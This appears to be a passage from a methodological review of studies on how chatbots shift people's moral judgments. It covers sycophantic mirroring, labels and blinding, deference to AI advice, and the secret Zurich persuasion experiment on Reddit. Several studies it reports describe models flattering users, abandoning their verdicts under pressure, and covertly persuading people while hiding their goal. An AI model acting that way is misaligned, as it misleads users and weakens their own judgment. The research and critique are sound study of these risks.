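*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) came close to this comparison without human participants. The study used 200 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Seven models first commented on each post as a story about someone else, then received the same text as a message from the user. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgment from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. The models rarely became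 harsher, whereas random variation would have produced shifts in both directions. Adding information about how the user had been feeling raised the rate for most models, including by 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini.

These figures probably overstate mirroring, because the two prompts differed in a second way. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the narrator in one prompt, but in the other they sent the user's message without a question, and even a candid friend may not judge a story unless asked. A mirroring study should ask the same question in both sessions.

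In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a user's opinion changes a model's moral judgments during a conversation. They had eleven recent models judge 240 short moral scenarios, then replayed identical transcripts with and without a line in which the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently. With the line included, GPT-5 mini abandoned its verdict 38 percentage points more often, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 25 points more often. The line had no effect on Claude Opus 5. How often a model gave way to a stated opinion had about zero rank correlation with how often it gave way when the user merely questioned its answer, so a study that tests only one kind of pushback may miss a model that gives way to another.

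The design includes a replay without the line because some changes of verdict have little to do with the user. Huang and Zhang also started conversations from an answer that a model gave only occasionally. Under pressure, most models went back to their usual answer, almost regardless of how the user objected. In a single conversation, that change would have looked like capitulation.

When an AI's verdicts shift towards its users' views, researchers can't assume that it has taken in their better reasons. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine mostly older models that experts or the majority favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models changed their answers more often towards the correct one than away from it (40% against 32%). On moral questions, where their initial answers matched the benchmark at about the rate expected by chance (50.3%),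 they moved towards and away from the benchmark's answer equally often, 37% of the time. They may have had little settled judgment on the moral questions to begin with.

### What agreeable verdicts do to people

Mirroring complicates measurement, and it also changes the people being measured. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In the most realistic of their three preregistered experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got a more critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of that gap may come from the critical chatbot making people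 less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports similar results from three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 people. An AI can thus considerably affect how firmly someone holds a view without influencing which side she takes.

Warning people that a chatbot may be sycophantic does not seem to stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that recruited 2,800 people and analysed 2,610. All of them discussed a personal conflict with the same chatbot, which had instructions to treat the user's conduct as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships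 and well-being.

The two warnings about agreement lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem less objective. People's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 to 0.09, which chance could explain, and their willingness to repair the conflict hardly changed. A small benefit remains possible because the confidence intervals for feeling in the right reached 0.19 and 0.20, above the 0.15 the team had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

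The experiment had no baseline. The researchers didn't ask people whether they were in the right until after the chat, and every chatbot was sycophantic. They could therefore compare one label with another, but they couldn't measure how far the chatbot had moved anyone, or how much influence a label could have removed.

### When both sides move

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues asked 266 Americans for an opinion, a confidence rating and a written reason on one of 50 controversial topics. Some participants then debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to start from the opposite position, while a comparison group read a single opposing statement. Afterwards, the researchers asked both the participants and the model for their positions.

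On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their answers by 0.87 points on average, against 0.75 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's answers changed by 1.19 points. The average gap between person and model shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the model's answers moved towards the person's. Anyone who looked only at the final gap might have wrongly credited the AI with persuading people.

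The study used random assignment, which a mirroring study needs. A third group debated a chatbot that could see their profile, their opinion and their reasons. That chatbot moved by 1.48 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shift, but the extra 0.29 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.62, so personalisation may have had no effect. Some of the movement may also not be mirroring. The researchers had assigned the model its starting position, and it could have been partly returning to what it would have said anyway. Asking the model for its view on each topic in a fresh session would have helped to separate this from mirroring.

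### A worked case: high ratings down, low ratings up

Teng and colleagues, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also recorded views first, then used them to decide which way the chatbot would argue. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Acts paired with a neutral chat served as controls. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all the acts again.

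Only 26 of them had given the chatbot ratings to push in both directions. Their averages were:

| | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ratings, chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Low ratings, chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues found that the high ratings immediately fell by 0.39 points and the low ones rose by 1.25. They report these changes as standardised effects of 0.735 and 1.576. A standardised effect divides the change by a measure of spread, so a modest change produces a large effect when ratings are close together.

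The rule that set the chatbot's direction had it push high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how they would have drifted without it because of regression to the mean. A rating reflects partly settled opinion and partly accident, such as a hurried reading or a bad morning. Very high ratings are more likely to have been raised by accidents, which tend not to recur, so these ratings tend to fall when people answer again. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

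If r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings when nothing happens in between, then:

expected second rating = overall mean + r × (first rating − overall mean)

Take r as 0.8, which is an assumption, and the overall mean as 6.06, the average starting rating of the 47 people who returned. With the starting averages to three decimals:

6.06 + 0.8 × (7.494 − 6.06) = 7.21

6.06 + 0.8 × (3.192 − 6.06) = 3.77

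Without any persuasion, the high ratings would still have fallen by 0.29 points, compared with the 0.39 observed, and the low ratings would have risen by 0.57 points, compared with the 1.25 observed. The chatbot therefore accounts for about 0.1 points of the shift toward leniency and 0.7 points of the shift toward strictness.

How much of the change drift explains depends heavily on r. People remember what they clicked five minutes ago, so the immediate correlation could well be above 0.8. Drift explains about a third of the fall and a quarter of the rise if r is 0.9, but more than the whole fall and about two-thirds of the rise if it is 0.7. The result also depends on which mean is used. These 26 people gave their control acts an average of 5.40, and using that instead of 6.06, a correlation of 0.8 predicts average ratings of 7.08 and 3.63, which again accounts for the entire fall.

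The steady average of 5.40 in the control condition is weak evidence against drift, because high and low ratings moving in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

Teng and colleagues state that supplementary analyses rule out regression to the mean. They split the control acts into those that people had rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Just after the chat, ratings had moved further in the persuasion condition than among the matching controls, both downwards (p = 0.045) and upwards (p = 0.008). Ratings of the controls had not changed detectably. This is fair evidence of an immediate effect, and it is stronger for shifts towards strictness than towards leniency.

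The two-week result is less secure. By then, ratings of the high-rated control acts had also fallen, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed the same. They interpret that stability as lasting influence. But if the control ratings just fell to the same level later, the chatbot only made the drop happen sooner. Comparing the full change from first rating to follow-up in persuaded and matched control acts would help settle this, but they do not report that comparison.

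A closer comparison would match people by their first rating at every point on the scale. For example, people who first gave an 8 and then talked to the persuasive chatbot would be compared with people who first gave an 8 and then talked to the neutral one. If the neutral group averages 7.6 on the second rating and the persuaded group averages 7.2, the chatbot's influence is 0.4 points, whatever the correlation. Better still, the researchers could wait for the first rating and then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that argues for leniency, one that argues for strictness, or a neutral one. Regression to the mean would affect all three groups alike, and the researchers could also see whether the chatbot can make a strict person stricter. Only people already at an end of the scale would have no room to move further in that direction.

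### What asking first costs

Answering a baseline question can affect a person's later answers. Wang and Koch draw on a long line of psychological work showing that people defend positions they have committed to. A dog owner who has just clicked "acceptable" may stick to that answer to stay consistent, and the study will then underestimate the AI's influence. Or the question may prompt her to think and reach a view she would not otherwise have considered that day.

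Asking the same question before and after a chat also reveals what the study is about, which invites demand effects. Teng and colleagues infer from the two chatbots' similar ratings that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but people can guess what a study is about and still like the chatbot. Asking participants what they thought the researchers were testing would have been more direct.

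Researchers can reduce both problems by asking the question a week earlier and mixing it in with twenty others. However, opinions may shift during that week for reasons unrelated to the AI.

They can also measure the cost by asking only a random half beforehand. Methodologists call the full version, which crosses asking with exposure, a Solomon four-group design. These are invented results for the dog study:

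| | Agreement at the end without the AI | Agreement at the end after the AI's argument | AI influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked beforehand | 57% | 66% | 9 points |
| Not asked beforehand | 55% | 70% | 15 points |

Asking people for their views beforehand raised agreement by 2 points on its own, and it cut the AI's influence from 15 points to 9. The people who weren't asked give the better estimate of what happens outside a study, where nobody fills in a questionnaire before opening a chatbot. Because people were randomly assigned, the opening level of agreement in the half who were asked is a good estimate for the other half, so the researchers can still calculate independent convergence there too.

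The design needs many participants. With 400 in each of the four groups, the 6-point difference between the two estimates of influence has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 15 points, so 1,600 participants are too few to show that asking people for their views first made any difference. Halving the width of that interval would take 6,400.

The researchers also can't detect mirroring in the half who were not asked for their views beforehand. They know how that half leaned on average but not how each person leaned, so they can't tell whether the AI gave someone its own verdict or repeated that person's.

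## Hiding who or what wrote the argument

A baseline and an unexposed group can show that an AI changed a dog owner's mind, but not whether its argument persuaded her or she gave the verdict extra weight because it came from an AI. Knowing the source could also make people give the verdict less weight, since some distrust advice about dogs from something that has never owned one. Researchers separate the effect of the argument from the effect of its source by controlling what participants know about the author.

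In the simplest design, participants read an argument without being told who or what wrote it. Researchers can also give everyone the same text and tell randomly assigned groups different things about its source. If an AI wrote the text, they can avoid false labels by telling one group so and telling the other nothing about the source. The difference between the groups' responses then measures the effect of disclosure. But to compare "an AI wrote this" with "a person wrote this", researchers have to give one group a false label.

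### Separating the words from the label

Researchers learn the most from false labels when they apply them to both human and AI texts. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) did this in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, using advice to a friend facing a breakup. People wrote 50 of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other 50, and each participant rated five. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that people had written the advice, that an AI had, or nothing about who wrote it. The table shows average satisfaction with the advice, on a five-point scale, among the 641 people included in the analysis of the first experiment.

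| | Told that a person wrote it | Told nothing | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Within a column the label stays the same and the words change. Within a row the words come from the same source and the label changes. Leaving out the middle column:

Effect of GPT-4's words = average of (4.13 − 3.64) and (3.91 − 3.52) = 0.44

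Effect of the AI label = average of (3.52 − 3.64) and (3.91 − 4.13) = −0.17

A study with only honest labels would have compared 3.64 for the human texts with 3.91 for GPT-4's, a lead of 0.27. The AI label would have hidden more than a third of the advantage that GPT-4's words had. The effect of the words is far larger than chance would produce. The differences between labels missed the team's strict threshold (p = 0.038, against 0.01). The AI label lowered scores slightly more for GPT-4's texts than for the human ones, but chance could easily explain that.

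Festor and colleagues took texts that GPT-4 had written to sound human and used the ones that earlier readers had found most human. This made the false labels easier to believe, but it also meant the texts were not typical AI advice. Festor and colleagues also dropped 288 people who misremembered their instructions. That left 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group without a label, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

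### Moral judgments from hidden authors

The Turing test measures whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. A moral Turing test does the same for moral judgments, and researchers can also use it to learn which judgments people prefer when they don't know who or what wrote them.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A philosophy student wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers varied which side each appeared on and did not mention AI while participants rated the passages. On average, participants agreed with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. They also rated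 GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy.

Aharoni and colleagues then asked participants who had written the passages, without listing AI as an option. Only seven people (2.5%) named a non-human source. But after the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80.1% of participants identified it more than half the time. The blinding worked because almost nobody thought of AI. These participants seldom used chatbots, and readers who use them every day may need less prompting to suspect AI.

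In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts with written reasons on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. They told 230 new participants from the start that some answers came from AI, then asked them to judge whether a person or an AI had written each answer and whether they agreed with it. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct guess about the source. They identified the source of 64% of answers when the AI answers came from the older version and 71% when they came from the newer one.

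Participants had no overall preference for human answers. They agreed more with the human answers on questions without moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. On the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's answers, though this was clear only for the newer version. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who wrote them.

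Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group. But they measured participants' beliefs about the source rather than assigning those beliefs, so people could have guessed "AI" because they disagreed. In a hypothetical example, readers agree with 60 of 100 answers, and guess that an AI wrote 24 of those 60 and 24 of the 40 they reject. Agreement is then 50% among the answers they attribute to AI (24 of 48) and 69% among those they attribute to people (36 of 52). This 19-point gap looks like bias, even though beliefs about the author did not affect anyone's agreement.

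### Clues that give the author away

Participants in that experiment took short answers, typos and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author. They associated AI with formal words such as "additionally", and with "appropriate", which GPT-3.5 often repeated from the question. In the versions edited to seem human, they suspected AI when they saw words that suggest weighing harms and benefits, such as "save" and "sacrificing". The models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several, but readers seem to expect them to be. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found the same expectation across four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants.

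Researchers can edit out some of these clues. Aharoni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of passages and removed phrases such as "In my opinion". GPT-4's passages were still longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324.

Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older version's answers in simple language, in under 120 characters and with occasional spelling mistakes. It was also told to imitate the phrasing of three human answers. The rewrites had too many typos, so the researchers corrected about a fifth of them. Length and typos then matched the human answers, and accuracy in identifying the source on the personal dilemmas fell below 60%, which was still better than guessing. First-person pronouns remained a clue to the source.

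The rewriting also left people with no clear preference for AI answers to personal dilemmas. Heavy editing may therefore remove part of what makes an argument persuasive, in which case the study measures the influence of an argument that no chatbot would give. It's safer to match length, grammar and stock phrases across both sources and leave the reasons unchanged. Cost-benefit wording is the hardest clue to remove, because it is often the argument itself. If an AI says that a dog's eight hours of distress outweigh its owner's convenience, an editor can't remove the weighing without changing the argument. Researchers could instead ask the human writers to argue on the same grounds.

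Since some clues will remain, researchers should also ask participants who they think wrote the text. This question should come after the final moral judgment, so that it doesn't raise suspicion too early, and should begin without mentioning AI, as Aharoni and colleagues did. The answers show how well participants could identify the source. Suppose 60% of people who read the AI's argument guess AI, compared with 40% of those who read a human one. If a separate labelled group shows that believing an AI wrote the text lowers agreement by 3 points, the extra AI guesses lower the AI group's result by about 0.6 points (0.20 × 3). Dropping everyone who guessed correctly would be worse than making this adjustment, because people's guesses may depend on how much they liked the argument.

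Readers don't always believe labels about who wrote a text either. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected AI behind comments labelled as human because the writing seemed too polished, while others saw typos or emotional language as signs of a person in comments labelled as AI. When participants ranked types of source, they put undisclosed authorship last, below AI. Hiding the source may therefore make readers wary in a way that neither label would.

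### What labels do to persuasion

Experiments that assign the label at random avoid the problem of people guessing who wrote a message from whether they disagree with it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points.

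Most participants believed the labels, 94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group. At most 10.7% of the human-label group can have thought that an AI wrote the message, so the labels raised the share who believed this by at least 84 percentage points. Dividing 1.04 by 0.84, as in the correction for unwanted AI use, gives an effect of about −1.2 points for believing that an AI wrote the message. The confidence interval would extend to about −3.4, a third of the messages' total effect, so a modest penalty remains possible. Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies on which people had weak views, and the labels may have a different effect on strong moral convictions.

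In the group that saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Participants in a blinded study still form beliefs about the source, so the result averages over those beliefs.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also found no significant effect of the label in conversations. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, introduced as either an AI or an "expert". With either introduction, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs. Of those who expected an expert, 45% later described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, disagree about the label,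 concluding that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite people perceiving them as AI.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that labelling an obvious chatbot as AI has little effect on how persuasive it is. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Compared with no label, a prominent AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale, and a preregistered test ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would have reacted had they believed that they were talking to a person.

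### Intentions, bias and arguing back

A third group in the same experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for, described its method and told it to conceal its goal. This cut persuasion by about 6.8 points, from roughly 13 to 6.3. This group rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported arguing back more, but still wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label. Because they learned the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

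Warnings about political bias have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Some first read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Judging by the transcripts, people who had read this warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of simply dismissing what ChatGPT wrote.

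An AI label can also make people argue less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner they believed to be either an AI or another participant. A language model wrote all of the partner's replies. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in trying to change an AI's position because they regarded it as fixed or doubted that an AI could hold an opinion at all.

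These results are consistent with each other if labels matter mainly by changing how hard people argue back. Learning that a chatbot has a hidden aim or favours the other party gives people a reason to resist. Learning only that an author is an AI usually doesn't, and it can make people resist less when they might otherwise have tried to persuade their partner. This could explain why Tomaino found a difference and Boissin and colleagues didn't. Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an expert, and people may see as little point in trying to change an expert's mind as a machine's.

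This explanation is still tentative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes before they asked about arguing back, and people whom the chatbot failed to convince may remember having argued more. None of these persuasion experiments tested moral verdicts, and people may judge a moral adviser by other standards. In the studies by Myers and Everett, people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future. But Krügel and colleagues found that the same advice on a trolley dilemma moved people's judgments under either label, so distrust need not reduce influence.

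### Blinded agreement is not independent convergence

Suppose the researchers in the year-long dog study add a group that reads the AI's argument without learning who wrote it. That group ends at 67% agreement, compared with 70% among people who know that an AI wrote it and 55% in the unexposed group. The rise from 40% to 70% then has three parts:

30 points = 15 (independent convergence) + 12 (the argument, with its source hidden) + 3 (knowing that the source is an AI)

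Blinding removes only the last 3 points. The 12 points are still AI influence, because the AI chose the reasons, the examples and the order. Hiding the author doesn't make an argument less one-sided if it leaves out the dogs that sleep contentedly all day. A researcher with a blinded group but no unexposed group would see a rise of 27 points and might attribute all of it to people's own judgment, when nearly half came from the AI's skilled advocacy.

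Blinding can also take away information that people have good reason to use. A dog owner who finds an anonymous argument convincing may reconsider after learning that a pet-sitting company instructed an AI to make it. A study of endorsement could therefore hide the source first, then reveal the author and its instructions to a random half of participants and ask everyone again. If agreement falls more in the informed half than in the other half, some of it depended on not knowing the source.

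### Deception and the r/changemyview experiment

Withholding an author's name is mildly deceptive, and using a false label is more so. Gallegos and colleagues told participants the true authorship at the end. Garcia and colleagues avoided deception by announcing at the start that some answers came from AI, but this led participants to look for clues.

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, without their consent. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, after checking the replies for harmful content. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, about one for every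 13 comments. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings rated the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The team had also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

The experiment had advantages over survey experiments because people were discussing opinions they had chosen to post and couldn't try to please researchers they didn't know about. But forum members who ask others to challenge their views are unusually open to persuasion, and a delta doesn't show what the person who awarded it would have thought a week later without the AI's reply. The team noted that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody could tell, since participants in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues hardly ever mentioned AI until asked, and most could then identify its work.

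The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before. The university stood by the committee's approval but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers decided not to publish.

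The researchers had argued in their draft that the results showed how easily networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. That is a real danger, and warning users would have changed what the team was trying to measure. The moderators replied that the experiment wasn't needed. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

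The critics have the better case, because the team could have learned much of this with consent. It could have asked forum members to volunteer for a study in which some replies over the next few months might come from AI, and told them which ones at the end. Volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, but the researchers could measure that by asking them to guess which replies came from AI. The suspicion might not distort the results much, since in most of the experiments that assigned labels at random, believing an AI wrote the argument made little difference to how much it changed people's views.

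## Verdicts without reasons and reasons without verdicts

Even when people don't know who wrote an argument, they may accept its conclusion without weighing its reasons. A dog owner might skim four paragraphs about lonely dogs, see the conclusion "so it is wrong", and agree. To learn what the reasons contribute, researchers have to present the AI's verdict and its reasons separately.

### The case for and against deference

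In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses what she calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as a friend's statement that it is wrong to eat animals. She accepts that people may gain moral knowledge by trusting such a claim, but says they usually don't gain moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why it is wrong to leave a dog alone all day can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and work out the verdict from the reasons. She can also do this for a similar case, such as a parrot that spends its days alone.

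People develop these abilities through practice, so an adviser can't simply give them to someone. Hills thinks they also matter for action. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions. He grants that its users could gain knowledge and act well, and that they should sometimes defer to it, but he worries about their character. Someone who learns from the app that causing suffering is wrong may still feel nothing when she sees it. The new belief may also remain unconnected to her other beliefs, so that she stops leaving the dog by itself but sees no problem in shutting a rabbit in a hutch all week.

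Howell's definition of deference matters for experiments. A person defers if someone else's belief both produces and *sustains* her own. If advice merely prompts her to see the reason for herself, and that reason then sustains her belief, she has not deferred.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. The couple may be biased because they stand to gain from one of the answers. The friend may also be better at telling fair from unfair, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa thinks that when examples of deference disturb us, it is for reasons other than the reliance on advice. If a man phones a friend to ask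 whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, we are troubled that he needed to ask.

Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference* and argues that deferring is sometimes a duty. His reason is that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and a moral expert may be less likely than they are to get the answer wrong.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Hills and Howell both allow that deferring can be the best choice for someone with poor judgment. But this justifies deferring only if people have reason to think the adviser is better placed to judge than they are. To learn whether deference to an AI is reasonable, researchers therefore need to test whether people defer more to a good adviser than to a bad one, as well as whether they defer at all.

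### Four groups instead of two

In the full design, researchers randomly assign each person to get the verdict, the reasons, both or neither. In the year-long dog study, 55% of the unexposed group ended up agreeing that leaving the dog is wrong, compared with 70% of those who read the AI's whole argument. The table adds two more groups, whose results are also invented.

| | No reasons | Reasons |
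|---|---|---|
| **No verdict** | 55% | 62% |
| **Verdict** | 68% | 70% |

Four comparisons follow:

Verdict by itself = 68 − 55 = 13 points

Reasons by themselves = 62 − 55 = 7 points

Reasons on top of the verdict = 70 − 68 = 2 points

Verdict on top of the reasons = 70 − 62 = 8 points

The reasons moved people by 7 points when there was no verdict to follow, but added only 2 points when there was one. A researcher with only the bottom row would see just the 2 points and might conclude that people hardly respond to reasons. The two effects overlap by 5 points (13 + 7 − 15) because either the verdict or the reasons would be enough to move some people, and those people are counted only once when they get both.

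All 15 points are AI influence, however they divide between verdict and reasons. Only the top left cell shows independent convergence.

The overlap is hard to estimate precisely. With 400 people in each group, the 7-point effect of reasons alone has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 14 points, and the interval for the overlap is about −4 to 14. Estimating the overlap to within 5 points would require about 1,400 people per group, or 5,600 in all.

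### Advice about pushing a man off a bridge

*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) reports the largest experiment on moral advice with and without reasons. An earlier version appeared as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). The researchers asked 1,269 people about the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Everyone first read advice that came from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. The advice recommended either pushing or not pushing, with or without a justification, which made eight conditions in total.

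The table shows how many people approved of pushing when the advice came from ChatGPT.

| ChatGPT's advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push him | 27% | 23% |

Reasoned advice left the two sides 43 points apart (70 − 27), and bare advice left them 54 points apart (77 − 23). If anything, the reasons made the advice less effective. If the eight groups were about the same size, the 11-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 25 points. Chance could explain the difference, but reasons are unlikely to have widened the gap by more than about 3 points. Krügel and colleagues also found no advantage for reasoned advice when they attributed the advice to a human.

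The study had no group without advice, so we can't tell how far either recommendation moved people. Suppose 40% would have approved of pushing the man without any advice. Then advice to push him, given without reasons, would have raised approval by 37 points, and advice against it would have lowered approval by 17. If 60% would have approved without advice, the increase would have been 17 points and the decrease 37.

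Krügel and colleagues also excluded people based on their answers to questions asked after the advice, so the advice may have affected who stayed in each group. If the longer, reasoned advice caused more inattentive people to fail the questions, those who remained in that group would have been more careful readers than those in the group with bare advice. This could not easily explain the gap of 40 to 50 points, but the comparison between reasoned and bare advice is more vulnerable to it.

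Their explanation is that advice offers people an easy escape from a dilemma. On this view, people facing two terrible options welcome anything that settles the matter, even without good reasons or much faith in the adviser. That would also explain why the human adviser's reasons added nothing.

### Uncles, laptops and fortune-telling squirrels

Landes and colleagues looked for two signs of deference in three experiments on everyday dilemmas. The first two experiments tested whether people follow advice more when they think better of the adviser, and the third tested whether advice works as well without reasons. Participants answered on a scale from −50 to 50, with a selfish option at one end and an altruistic option at the other. In one dilemma, the selfish option was to sell a laptop online for $300, and the altruistic option was to keep a promise to sell it to an uncle for $200.

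In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Selfish advice produced answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. The supposed source made no detectable difference to this effect, although people rated the philosopher as the more reliable adviser. This experiment also had no group without advice and no baseline.

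The second experiment, with 490 people, recorded answers before and after the advice and varied the adviser's track record. Participants asked their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either very useful or quite useless. When one person asked the useless version about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, ratings of the advice averaged −33 for the useless version and 38 for the useful one.

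AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible, reasoned advice on the laptop or on a used car. Selfish and altruistic advice moved answers 24 points apart when it came from the useful version, and 29 points apart when the same advice came from the useless version. The 5-point difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval about −5 to 15), but people showed no sign of discounting advice from a source that had just produced nonsense.

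This looks bad for anyone who hopes that people defer only to reliable advisers. It is also how people would behave if they weren't deferring at all, because a good reason is as good from a fool as from a sage. The third experiment tried to separate these explanations. It gave 663 people selfish advice from the useful AdviceAI in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons:** the advice from the earlier experiments, which said for instance that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades.
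- **No reasons:** a recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma, to match the length of the other versions.
- **Absurd reasons:** a recommendation backed by claims that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

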